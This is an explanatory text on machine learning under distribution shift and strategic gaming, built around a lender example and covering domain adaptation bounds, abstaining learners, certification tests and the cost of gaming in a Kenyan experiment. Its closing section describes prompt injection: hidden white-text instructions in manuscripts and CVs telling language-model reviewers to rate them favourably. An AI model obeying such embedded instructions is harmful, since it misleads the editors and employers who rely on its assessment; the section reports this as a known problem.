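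A richer class of models may contain a better joint model, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of models that can tell the populations apart, which can raise the discrepancy. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two mixed samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one can. The discrepancy between the samples is small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear one.

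### The term that needs new labels

The lender cannot estimate λ from its two samples, because λ includes a model's errors on new applicants, whose outcomes the lender does not have. If every label flips while the inputs stay the same, the discrepancy is zero and the error on old loans may be zero too. But each model is then wrong about the new applicants exactly where it was right about the old ones, so λ is 100%. The bound still holds, but the lender cannot detect the flip because none of its measurements change.

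This matters for a popular family of methods that transform the inputs until old and new cases look alike. The transformation reduces the discrepancy, and fitting the training loans keeps the error on P low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows by a counterexample that the error on Q can be high even when both conditions hold.

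A lender could run into the problem by replacing each applicant's income with a rank within the region. Suppose incomes run from $20,000 to $40,000 in the old region and from $40,000 to $60,000 in the new one. In both regions, only people earning between $30,000 and $50,000 repay, so a rule that approves incomes in that interval would be right about everyone. After the change to ranks, the two regions have identical input distributions, but the upper half repays in the old region and the lower half in the new one. A model that approves the upper half makes no errors on old loans and is wrong about every new applicant. The change removes the discrepancy but raises λ from 0% to 100%.

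### Two impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can, in general, do without either the discrepancy term or the joint-model term in the bound, even under covariate shift. Covariate shift and a small discrepancy are not enough, nor are covariate shift and a good joint model. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the learner's model err on at least half of the new cases with a probability of at least one half.

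The construction for a small discrepancy can be applied to lending. All debts are whole numbers of dollars from 1 to 2,000. The old borrowers, who all repaid, have odd debts, and the new applicants have even debts. Each of the lender's models approves applicants whose debt is below a threshold and rejects the rest. Two such models disagree only about debts between their thresholds, and any range of debts contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even numbers, with a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points.

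In one possible world, every applicant with an even debt repays, and in another, every such applicant defaults. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, because no debt occurs in both the old and new populations, so no debt can have different repayment rates in the two. The lender sees the same old loans and new applications in both worlds, so it cannot tell which world it is in. Every prediction about a new applicant is right in one world and wrong in the other, so a model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. Any model the lender chooses therefore errs on at least half of the new applicants in one of the worlds.

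Suppose a lender's old borrowers had debts spread uniformly from $0 to $100,000. Those with debts between $97,000 and $99,000 defaulted, and the others repaid. All new applicants have debts above $99,000. Above that level, the old debts are odd dollar amounts and the new ones are even, so no applicant's debt matches an old borrower's. If the new applicants all repay, a model that approves everyone is right about all of them and wrong about 2% of the old borrowers. If they all default, a model that rejects everyone above $97,000 is right about all of them and wrong about 1% of the old borrowers. In both cases there is a good joint model, meaning one that is accurate on both groups, but the lender cannot tell which of the two models it needs.

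Reweighting does not solve the problem. It has to match ranges of debt because no old borrower owes exactly the same amount as a new applicant. It therefore gives nearly all the weight to the old borrowers above $99,000, who repaid, and leads the lender to approve everyone. Ordinary training sets the threshold at $97,000, which has the lower error on old loans. If the new applicants repay, reweighting is right about all of them and ordinary training is wrong about all of them; if they default, the results are reversed. Assigning a tiny probability to the missing debts would create formal overlap between the populations, but an ordinary sample would still contain none of those debts.

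The earlier bound guarantees that a model that does well on old loans will also have low error on new ones if the discrepancy is small and a good joint model exists. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant here, because assuming it cannot replace either of these conditions and adds nothing when both hold.

These constructions are worst cases, and no lender believes that odd and even debts behave differently. Ben-David and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice. A lender could rule out both constructions by assuming that applicants with similar debts behave similarly. But in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most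 of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new population, which are usually cheaper.

A few labelled cases from the new population help much more. In either construction, the lender could tell which world it is in from one repaid loan. *A theory of learning from different domains* also analyses how to combine a few new labels with many old ones by minimising a weighted average of the two error rates. Once the number of new labelled loans exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by (½ d + λ)², the bound is lowest when the lender ignores the old loans altogether. With a VC dimension of 14 and the figures above, this threshold is about 72 loans. It is this low as much because the bound is pessimistic as because new labels are valuable.

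### Letting the model abstain

The two-world argument applies to a model that must answer every case. Goldwasser and colleagues drop this requirement in a framework they call PQ learning, which lets the model abstain. A lender's model, for example, could pass an application to a loan officer. A guarantee of few errors is then not enough on its own, because a model could meet it by always abstaining.

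A PQ learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It returns a model h and a set S of inputs on which h makes predictions. The learner succeeds if, for any P and Q, with high probability, the share of cases from Q that h answers wrongly plus the share of cases from P that it refuses is at most ε. The definition limits refusals on P because refusals on Q cannot be limited in general. For example, if the new applicants are nothing like the old ones, the model should refuse them all.

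The learner needs the unlabelled cases from Q because almost every model is wrong somewhere, and Q may be concentrated exactly there. A single odd application gives no warning, but a thousand like it do. The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, looks for such concentrations:

1. Train a model h that fits all the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a rival model that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new cases as possible.
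3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new cases, refuse every input on which the two differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all the inputs that are still accepted.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. In step 2, the algorithm scores a rival by counting the new cases where it disagrees with h, then subtracting a penalty for each training example where it disagrees with h. With n training examples and n new cases, the penalty is large enough that one disagreement on a training example outweighs disagreement on all n new cases.

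Suppose that past borrowers with debts up to $40,000 repaid, those with debts of $60,000 or more defaulted, and nobody had debts in between. The lender's model, h, puts the threshold at $50,000. Of 1,000 new applicants, 100 have debts between $40,000 and $50,000, and 200 have debts between $50,000 and $60,000. With ε = 5%, the algorithm first finds a rival model with a threshold at $60,000, which fits the old loans equally well but disagrees with h on 20% of the new applicants. It therefore declines to predict for applicants with debts between $50,000 and $60,000. Next it finds a rival with a threshold at $40,000, which disagrees with h on another 10%, and it declines to predict for those applicants too. No rival remains, so the lender uses h for everyone else. If only 30 new applicants had debts between $40,000 and $50,000, the algorithm would have let h predict for them, risking at most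 30 errors.

The limit on errors follows because the true labelling rule is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with h on every training example, since h fits them all. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the accepted new cases, the true rule would disagree with h on those cases, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The limit on refusals follows because Rejectron never refuses a training example, so it will rarely refuse further cases from P, by an argument like the one behind PAC learning.

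With n examples of each kind and a VC dimension of d, the theorem promises, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate on Q of at most 2ε* and a refusal rate on P of at most ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With linear scorecards (d = 14), a million old loans, a million new applications and δ = 5%, ε* is 4.0%. The lender would wrongly judge at most 8.1% of new applicants and refuse at most 4.0% of applicants like the old ones.

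The lender can also calculate a limit on refusals in the new region if it knows how much the populations overlap. In the example with the two groups, no kind of applicant is more than five times as common as before (the largest importance weight is 5), so the model refuses at most 5 × 4.0%, or about 20%, of new applicants. Large weights, which made the weighted estimate noisy, also raise this limit, so the model may leave more cases to the loan officers.

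PQ learning needs more data than ordinary PAC learning. The number of examples grows with d/ε², as in agnostic learning, instead of d/ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. They also show that PQ learning is sensitive to noise. If even the best rule errs on 1% of cases in both populations, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals together stay below the order of √0.01, or 10%. In lending, the best rule probably errs on more than 1% of cases.

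A related theorem covers new cases that someone has chosen after inspecting h, provided the algorithm receives the whole batch before refusing any of it. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, then either filled the test set with copies of letters it got wrong or mixed in capitals. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels kept accuracy high and refused mostly the copies and the capitals.

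Refusals can also be harmful. Commercial programs that infer gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate for darker-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on photographs of lighter-skinned people. A PQ learner might reduce the errors by refusing to classify many darker-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using it in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning at all. The lender's refusals would likewise fall mainly on the kinds of applicants it has rarely served.

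### Certifying a model for a new population

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose a test that makes one decision about the whole new population. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It either accepts and returns a model, or rejects and promises nothing. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

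- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the model's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under P, the algorithm accepts.

An algorithm that always rejects would be sound, and one that always accepts would be complete. Only the combination is useful.

Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can be turned into such a test. The lender runs the PQ learner and rejects the new population if the model refuses too many applicants. If P and Q are the same, the model refuses few applicants and the lender accepts the population. Whenever the lender accepts, the model's error rate on all new applicants is at most the rate of wrong answers plus the small share of refusals.

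Researchers study the weaker promise to reduce computing time. In each round, Rejectron must find the rule that best fits an artificial dataset in which old cases have the labels h gives them and new cases have the opposite labels. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) states that all known algorithms for PQ learning rely on subroutines for problems that are hard even for simple classes.

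The main method of Klivans and colleagues avoids this search by comparing moments, which are the averages of the features, their squares and pairwise products, and longer products of up to k factors. If the moments of the new applications clearly differ from those of the old ones, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the old labels and uses the polynomial's sign to predict.

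Matching moments help because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old applicants are also close on the new ones, and this applies to the fitted polynomial. The method then works for any labelling rule that lies between two polynomials that are close to each other. But the number of moments grows quickly with the degree. Thirteen features have 104 moments up to degree 2 and more than a million up to degree 10.

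For labelling rules that draw a straight boundary (halfspaces), combining moments with other checks gives a running time of d^O(log 1/ε), where d is now the number of features. This result assumes that the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and that some halfspace makes no errors. Efficient algorithms also exist for small decision trees when the training inputs are uniformly distributed yes-or-no features. For some other classes, such a test takes much longer than learning under P. For example, when turning on a feature can never change a yes to a no, known PAC algorithms take roughly 2^√d time, while any sound and complete test needs time exponential in d.

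The definition of completeness is also weak, because a test that rejects whenever it finds any difference between P and Q satisfies it. Such a test would reject every new region a lender entered, since there is always some difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues address this by requiring tests to accept a wide class of harmless shifts. For certain classes of rules, their algorithms accept any new population whose inputs are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in a narrow region, even if it is quite unlike the old one.

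They achieve this with a localised version of the discrepancy. The original discrepancy covers all pairs of models, which is partly why it is pessimistic and hard to compute. The localised version covers only the model the lender wants to use and a neighbourhood of rules certain to contain the true one. For example, when rules combine several straight boundaries, successful training on Gaussian inputs places the boundaries almost correctly, so the test only has to check that not too many new cases lie close to them.

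This check takes polynomial time in the number of features and the accuracy required. It is separate from training, so a hospital with modest computers could test a model that a large company had trained. But the efficient tests depend on assumptions about the training inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution, that loan records do not satisfy. No comparable certificate exists yet for an arbitrary credit model.

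### The labelling rule has to stay the same

PQ learning and testable learning allow the inputs to change in any way, but their basic forms assume that one rule from the hypothesis class correctly labels both the old and the new cases. Rejectron's proof uses this assumption because the true rule counts as a possible rival only if it fits the old loans and also describes the new ones. If a recession changes who repays, the rule no longer does both, and the algorithm may stop while h is wrong about most of the applicants it accepts.

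Goldwasser and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for detecting illegal images, because the law defines such images by their content. The assumption fails if the law changes, and it is doubtful for records that leave out relevant facts, such as the earlier loan form that didn't ask about employment.

Testable learning has a version for labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly. Soundness then allows an error proportional to λ, the smallest combined error of one model on both populations, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues bring the error close to the best possible value. But the lender still cannot check λ without new outcomes. If all the labels flip and the inputs stay the same, completeness requires the algorithm to accept. The certificate remains formally correct because λ is then so large that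 the error bound guarantees nothing.

Both methods also need a batch of cases from the new population. A lender that must decide immediately on its first applicant in a new region has no such batch, although it could review its early decisions later.

### Naming the shifts in advance

Distributionally robust optimisation does not need a sample from the new population. The lender instead specifies a set U of distributions that it wants to be prepared for, and picks the model whose worst risk over this set is lowest:

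minimise over θ: max over Q in U of the risk of model θ on Q

In the earlier comparison, the first model errs on 2% of salaried and 30% of self-employed applicants, and the second on 0.5% and 35%. If U allows any share of self-employed applicants from 10% to 50%, the first model's worst error rate is 16% and the second's is 17.75%. The lender chooses the first because its worst error rate is lower, although the second does better on the old mix. The training method that raised accuracy for the worst-served group in the toxic-comment test applies the same principle to groups named beforehand.

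A larger set U protects against more shifts but lowers accuracy when they do not occur. If U allows any mix of the two groups, a third model that errs on 17% of each group has a lower worst-case error rate than the other two, whose rates are 30% and 35%. On the old mix, however, the third model still errs on 17% of applicants, compared with 4.8% for the first.

The set can also include concept shifts. Suppose the lender allows up to 10% of the probability in the joint distribution of applications and outcomes to move anywhere. The first model's error rate can then rise from 4.8% to at most 14.8%, whether the inputs change, the outcomes change or both. The 10% is an assumption. The lender may find from new applications that it is too low, but cannot use them to confirm that it is high enough.

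## What happens when people game a model?

As the Oxford shoes example showed, a lender's choice of rule can change its applicants' data. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates gaming with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books in the home should help a school pick its students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

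*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes cases of manipulation in public programmes. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

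Because gaming responds to the rule, a lender can try to predict the response to each possible rule before it picks one.

### A published rule and the response to it

Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their features. The cost of changing depends on both the original features and the new ones. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The others adopt the accepted features that have the lowest cost to reach, if that cost is less than acceptance is worth to them. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who were qualified before anyone changed their features, so it should compare rules by the errors they make after people have responded.

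Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with a score of at least 0.6 will repay. Approval is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and raising a score by 0.01 costs $100, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.1. We call this limit their reach.

If the lender publishes a threshold of 0.6, applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 raise their scores to 0.6 and get loans they will not repay, so the lender is wrong about 100 out of 1,000 applicants. If it publishes a threshold of 0.7, everyone who starts at 0.6 or above can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no errors.

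Qualified applicants pay for this accuracy. Of the 400 qualified applicants, the 100 who start between 0.6 and 0.7 have to spend money to show that they are qualified. They spend $500 each on average, and those who start at 0.6 spend nearly the whole value of the loan. Under the lower threshold, 100 unqualified applicants would have spent the same total. The stricter rule has moved the cost of gaming from unqualified applicants to qualified ones, which an error rate does not measure.

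The stricter threshold works perfectly only because everyone has the same reach. Now suppose that half the applicants cannot change their scores at all and the other half have a reach of 0.2. The average reach is still 0.1. For a threshold t, the error rate is

½ |t − 0.6| + ½ |t − 0.8|

The first term covers the applicants who cannot game the model and the second those who can. The sum is 10% for every threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, and higher for any other. Within that range, the lender can choose who suffers from the errors but not how many there are. At 0.6 it approves 100 unqualified applicants, all of whom can game the model. At 0.8 it rejects 100 qualified applicants, half of the qualified applicants who cannot.

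### Learning a rule that people respond to

In this example the lender knew the true cut-off. A lender that has only past loans has to learn a rule from them. The PAC guarantee does not automatically apply to that rule, because gaming changes which applicants each rule in the hypothesis class accepts. For example, a rule that accepts scores of at least 0.7 in effect accepts everyone who starts at 0.6 or higher.

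*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) defines a strategic VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules in a class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way after those people have responded to each rule. If this number is d, then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The examples must show people's features before any gaming.

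The strategic VC dimension can be far larger than the ordinary one. Filmus and colleagues illustrate this with a class that is simpler than their unlearnable class from earlier and can be built for any number n of applicants. For two applicants, it contains four rules, each of which accepts only the exact scores in the second column. The applicants start at 1⅓ and 2⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓.

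| Whom the rule should accept | Scores it accepts | Applicant at 1⅓ (can reach 1 to 1⅔) | Applicant at 2⅓ (can reach 2 to 2⅔) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| The first applicant | 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| The second applicant | 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Both | 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

Without movement, the class has VC dimension 1. The digits after the decimal point differ from rule to rule, so no two rules accept the same score. If one rule accepts two scores, no other rule can accept just one of them. Once people can move by ⅓, these small differences between scores stop mattering, and the four rules produce all four combinations of decisions.

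Adding a third applicant at 3⅓ requires eight rules, one for each subset of the applicants. The rule for the first and third applicants accepts 1.101 and 3.101, and the others follow the same pattern. With n applicants, the ordinary VC dimension is still 1, but the strategic VC dimension is n. The full theorem gives a single class of VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite for every fixed reach, however small.

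No lender would use such rules, and several results show that more natural ones remain learnable. Suppose a lender uses a linear scorecard that adds the points for income and savings and approves totals of at least 100, while each applicant can move a distance of 5 in any direction. The most effective move raises both features equally and adds about 7.1 points, so the lender in effect approves everyone who starts at 92.9 or more. That rule is also a linear scorecard, so gaming adds no new rules to the class. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension of linear rules on d features is at most d + 1 (14 for thirteen characteristics), the same as without gaming, if the cost of a given change is a norm (a measure of distance) and is the same for everyone.

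If the cost varies from person to person, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules can be infinite even with two features. The proof places one point on a circle for each possible combination of decisions. With applicants A and B, the four points are "neither", "A only", "B only" and "both". A can reach "A only" and "both", and B can reach "B only" and "both". A straight line can separate any one point from the others, and a linear rule that accepts only that point's side of the line accepts exactly the applicants who can reach it. The same construction works for any number of applicants.

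Another sufficient condition is a limit on the number of moves available to each person. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) represents the possible moves as a graph, with an arrow from each set of features to every other set that a person with those features could adopt. If nobody has more than k moves, a class of VC dimension d has a strategic VC dimension of about d log k, up to a further logarithmic factor.

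A counting argument shows why the number of moves matters so little. The decision about a person depends only on how the rule labels their original features and at most k alternatives, so the decisions about n people depend on at most n(k + 1) sets of features. A class of VC dimension d can label these in at most (e·n(k + 1)/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. To produce all 2ⁿ combinations of decisions, it needs at least 2ⁿ labellings. With d = 14 and ten moves per person, this is impossible for more than 110 people. With a hundred moves, the limit rises only to 162. In the construction with decimal codes, each applicant can reach infinitely many scores, so this argument gives no limit.

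Filmus and colleagues give a more general condition. They consider rules and moves described by formulas that use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. An applicant gets a loan if there exists a position that they can reach and the rule accepts. Adding "there exists" to the formula keeps it within the same logical language, and a theorem from mathematical logic limits how many different labellings such a formula can produce. The result covers linear and polynomial rules, decision trees and many neural networks, with most common measures of distance. It excludes formulas that oscillate endlessly, such as the sine-wave class described earlier.

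This generality makes the bounds loose. If the formulas contain exponentials, the general theorem leaves one constant unspecified, although Filmus and colleagues can calculate explicit bounds for many common cases. If the formulas contain only polynomials, the bound on the strategic VC dimension is on the order of k²l log D, with k parameters, l features and formulas of complexity D. For a linear scorecard with thirteen characteristics, k²l alone is 2,548, whereas Sundaram and colleagues obtain 14 by using the shape of linear rules.

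Hardt and colleagues show that some costs make learning easier than it would be without gaming. They call a cost separable if it equals the value of the final position minus the value of the starting position, or zero if that is negative. Buying books fits this description. Let m be the lowest value among the positions that a rule accepts. A person gets accepted if m minus their starting value is less than acceptance is worth to them. Any rule, however complicated, therefore accepts everyone whose starting value exceeds some number, and the lender only has to find the best number. This takes little data or computing time, even when the true labelling rule is too complicated to learn.

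An easy learning problem can still produce an inaccurate rule, because the guarantee only compares the learned rule with the best one possible under gaming. If the number of books predicts little about a child once parents have started buying them, the algorithm will quickly find the best rule, but that rule will be poor. For the lender with two kinds of applicants, even the best threshold is wrong 10% of the time.

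Finding a good rule can also take too long. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Sundaram and colleagues find that differences in the outcomes people want do not increase the number of examples needed to learn a linear rule, but can make the computation intractable. They give the example of early American guidance on COVID-19 testing. People who could work from home often wanted a test, while some with low incomes and no sick leave avoided one because a positive result would cost them their wages.

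All of this assumes that the lender knows what people looked like before they responded to the model. Cohen and colleagues point out that a lender can learn this by approving everyone or rejecting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change anything. Of the two, only approving everyone would also show who repays, but the lender would bear the losses on loans that aren't repaid.

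### The cost of gaming in Nairobi

To choose a rule this way, a lender needs to know how much it costs applicants to change each feature. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs such as the revenue a spammer loses by removing a link. Björkegren and colleagues measured the costs by paying people to game a model.

Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and asked them to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of their calls or messages. The app imitated those of digital lenders common in Kenya, which turn phone records into credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they predicted other characteristics, including income and intelligence, and paid people according to the prediction.

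In some weeks, participants received no incentive, which showed their ordinary behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one activity, for example 3 shillings per text message sent. Their responses showed how hard each activity was to change. For each US cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts that week. For each cent offered per person called during working hours, the number of people they called then rose by only about 0.5. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple quantities such as the average length of calls were easier to change than complex ones such as how much that length varied.

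People also differed in their ability to game the model. The person at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than the person at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of about 10%.

The researchers then used the costs to choose new decision rules. They assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount Δ costs ½cΔ², where c depends on the behaviour and the person. If the rule pays b for each unit, the person gains bΔ − ½cΔ², which is highest at Δ = b/c. The rule therefore pays each person an extra b²/c. If c is the same for everyone, so is the extra, and the decision-maker can subtract it, just as the lender raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. If c varies between people, the differences in b²/c remain as errors. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method chooses the weights that predict best after everyone has responded,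 so it gives less weight to behaviours that are cheap to change.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a case designed to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, in which one behaviour was highly predictive but very easy to change. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 without gaming and 3,961 with it. Even the formula that generated the data had an error of 3,745 with gaming, so a better estimate of the true relationship would have helped little. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.9 with gaming but 9.2 without it, which was much worse than regression.

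In the last stage of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. Some had to work out the app's formula for themselves. Others saw it in plain words (for example, 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, plus 5 for every 10 calls made) and could use sliders to calculate the effect of changing their behaviour.

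Publishing the formula reduced the predictive performance of the standard rules by 23% on average (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the strategy-robust rules by about 8%. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, reports a loss of 9.3% for the strategy-robust rules (standard error 4.2 points). Both losses are quite uncertain, but the estimated gap between them is large.

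How much publishing a rule increases its error also depends on what the rule predicts. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) uses the estimated costs to calculate each rule's expected error. For income, publication raises the typical error of the standard rule from $3.57 to $3.88 and that of the strategy-robust rule from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, no rule's error changes by more than two cents. The appendix also tests a cheaper way to measure costs, by asking people how they would respond to a reward. A rule based on their answers has a predicted error of $3.64 for income after publication, so it avoids most of the standard rule's increase.

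Phone records in this experiment predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining only about 2% of its variation, compared with about 76% of the variation in an index of phone activity. The participants had also attended a discussion of how to change each behaviour. Most borrowers have not, though they have more than a week to learn. For a credit model, the experiment is better evidence that people's responses can be measured and predicted than it is for any particular percentage.

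### How rational is the response?

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule, calculates the best response and carries it out exactly. In the first example, it predicts that after the lender publishes a threshold of 0.7, no applicants will score between 0.6 and 0.7 and a tenth of applicants will score exactly 0.7. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) object to such sharp jumps and propose a model in which people respond with some noise.

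The difference can reverse the lender's best choice. Suppose that only 70% of the applicants who could profitably raise their scores do so. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves 70 unqualified applicants out of 1,000. At 0.7, it rejects the 30 qualified applicants who could have raised their scores but did not, so the stricter threshold is still better. But if only 40% raise their scores, the lower threshold leads to 40 errors and the higher one to 60. A lender that prepares for perfectly rational applicants would then do worse than one that ignores gaming, and all its additional errors would be rejections of qualified people.

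Behavioural models also allow for systematic mistakes, such as spending too much effort on a feature that hardly affects the score. The Kenyan study gives some reason to expect such mistakes, because people in its focus groups had trouble with decimals and complicated formulas. The researchers therefore rounded the weights and expressed them per ten texts or calls, but few lenders use scoring formulas that simple.

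People may also respond to an assessor when they know nothing about its rule. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Participants who thought that an AI system rather than a person would assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions. They believed that an AI system would value analytical qualities more. If that belief is wrong, people waste effort changing how they present themselves and may even reduce their chances.

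The strategy-robust rules in Kenya worked better than the standard ones even though they assumed a best response, which is a point in favour of the rational model. But their costs were estimated from what people actually did, which already reflected some of the confusion and inertia. The simulation suggests that rough estimates can be enough to avoid the worst results. Doubling the estimated costs and ignoring all interactions between behaviours raised the error from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the 3,961 of ordinary regression. But gaming in the simulation was extreme. When few people respond, as in the 40% example, anticipating their response helps less and mistakes in doing so do more harm.

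### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

People can't game a rule if they don't know it and have no idea what it rewards. The lender can then use the true cut-off of 0.6, make no errors and put no burden on anyone. Many companies rely on secrecy for this reason, and update their models when they notice accuracy has fallen. The 23% loss in Kenya is an estimate of how much a standard model there benefited from secrecy.

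However, a rule is hard to keep secret for long. Hardt and colleagues note that information about it can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. Regulators may also require disclosure. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. In Kenya, each rule had to stay secret for only a week, and the researchers never gave people a secret rule for a characteristic after showing them the formula for it. A lender that uses one model for years gives its applicants many more chances to learn how it works.

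A partial leak can be worse for the lender than publication. Suppose that half the applicants have found out the threshold and can raise their scores by up to 0.1, while the other half don't know it and leave their scores unchanged. Reach again varies between people, so the lender's error rate is at least 5%, whereas publishing a threshold of 0.7 would have avoided all errors. These errors would fall on applicants without well-informed friends.

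*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies another problem. A lender that hides its rule no longer knows what people are responding to, yet almost all methods for strategic classification assume that people respond to the actual rule. Suppose the lender secretly raises its threshold to 0.7 to allow for gaming, but applicants have heard that it is 0.6. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 expect to be approved and do nothing, so the lender rejects 100 qualified people. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 game the model to reach 0.6, and the lender rejects them too. The error rate is 10%, the same as if the lender had published a threshold of 0.6 and ignored gaming.

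Secrecy therefore protects best when it is complete, and a lender that keeps its rule completely secret should not also correct for gaming, since none takes place. A lender that expects its rule to become known does better to design the rule for publication. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from a secret rule to a published strategy-robust one would reduce performance by less than about 8% in their setting. A lender could weigh that loss against the risk that a secret standard model fails suddenly, and against applicants' interest in knowing how it judges them.

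### Gaming and improvement

In the examples so far, raising a score did not make anyone more likely to repay. But some of what people do to satisfy a rule is useful. Cohen and colleagues contrast cheating in an exam, which leaves a student's knowledge unchanged, with studying hard for it. Theorists call the second kind of change "improvement" because it alters the quality that the model is meant to predict.

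In the lender's example, assume that anyone who raises their score to 0.6 actually becomes able to repay. With a threshold of 0.6, the 100 applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 improve, so the lender has 500 good borrowers instead of 400 and makes no errors. A threshold of 0.7, which was best for gaming, is now the wrong choice. The lender still makes no errors, but it has only 400 good borrowers, and a quarter of them had to make an unnecessary effort.

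The lender's past loans look the same in both cases. They show that people with a score of 0.6 or more repay and others do not, but they do not answer the causal question of what happens to repayment when someone raises their score. For example, regular savers may repay because their savings carry them through a bad month, or careful people may both save and repay without the saving causing the repayment. Rewarding saving would increase repayment under the first explanation, but would only increase saving under the second. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

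The lender could find out by paying a random selection of customers to save and comparing their repayment with that of the other customers. The researchers in Kenya also assigned rewards at random, but they did so to measure how much behaviour changed. To distinguish improvement from gaming, they would also have had to check whether the people they paid to make more calls went on to earn more.

A change can also be informative without improving anyone. Suppose all applicants start with a score of 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, but qualified applicants can raise it by 0.2 and unqualified ones by only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, exactly the qualified applicants get loans. Economists have long studied signals of this type, such as a degree that is easier to get for people who are better at the job. Björkegren and colleagues find in a simulation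 that gaming can make a model's predictions more accurate when the people who can game it most easily are the ones the decision-maker is looking for.

Learning can also be statistically hard when people respond to a model by improving rather than gaming it. Filmus and colleagues cite a class of finite VC dimension that is not learnable when people can improve. A lender that welcomes applicants' efforts to improve therefore still needs a sufficiently structured set of candidate rules to learn from a limited number of loans.

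### Gaming language models

Some forms of gaming take so little effort that a stricter threshold does not prevent them. Companies and scientific reviewers now use language models to read applications and manuscripts, and a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to assess. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding research manuscripts with hidden instructions to give a positive review, for example in white text on a white background. Job applicants have tried the same trick on CV-screening software.

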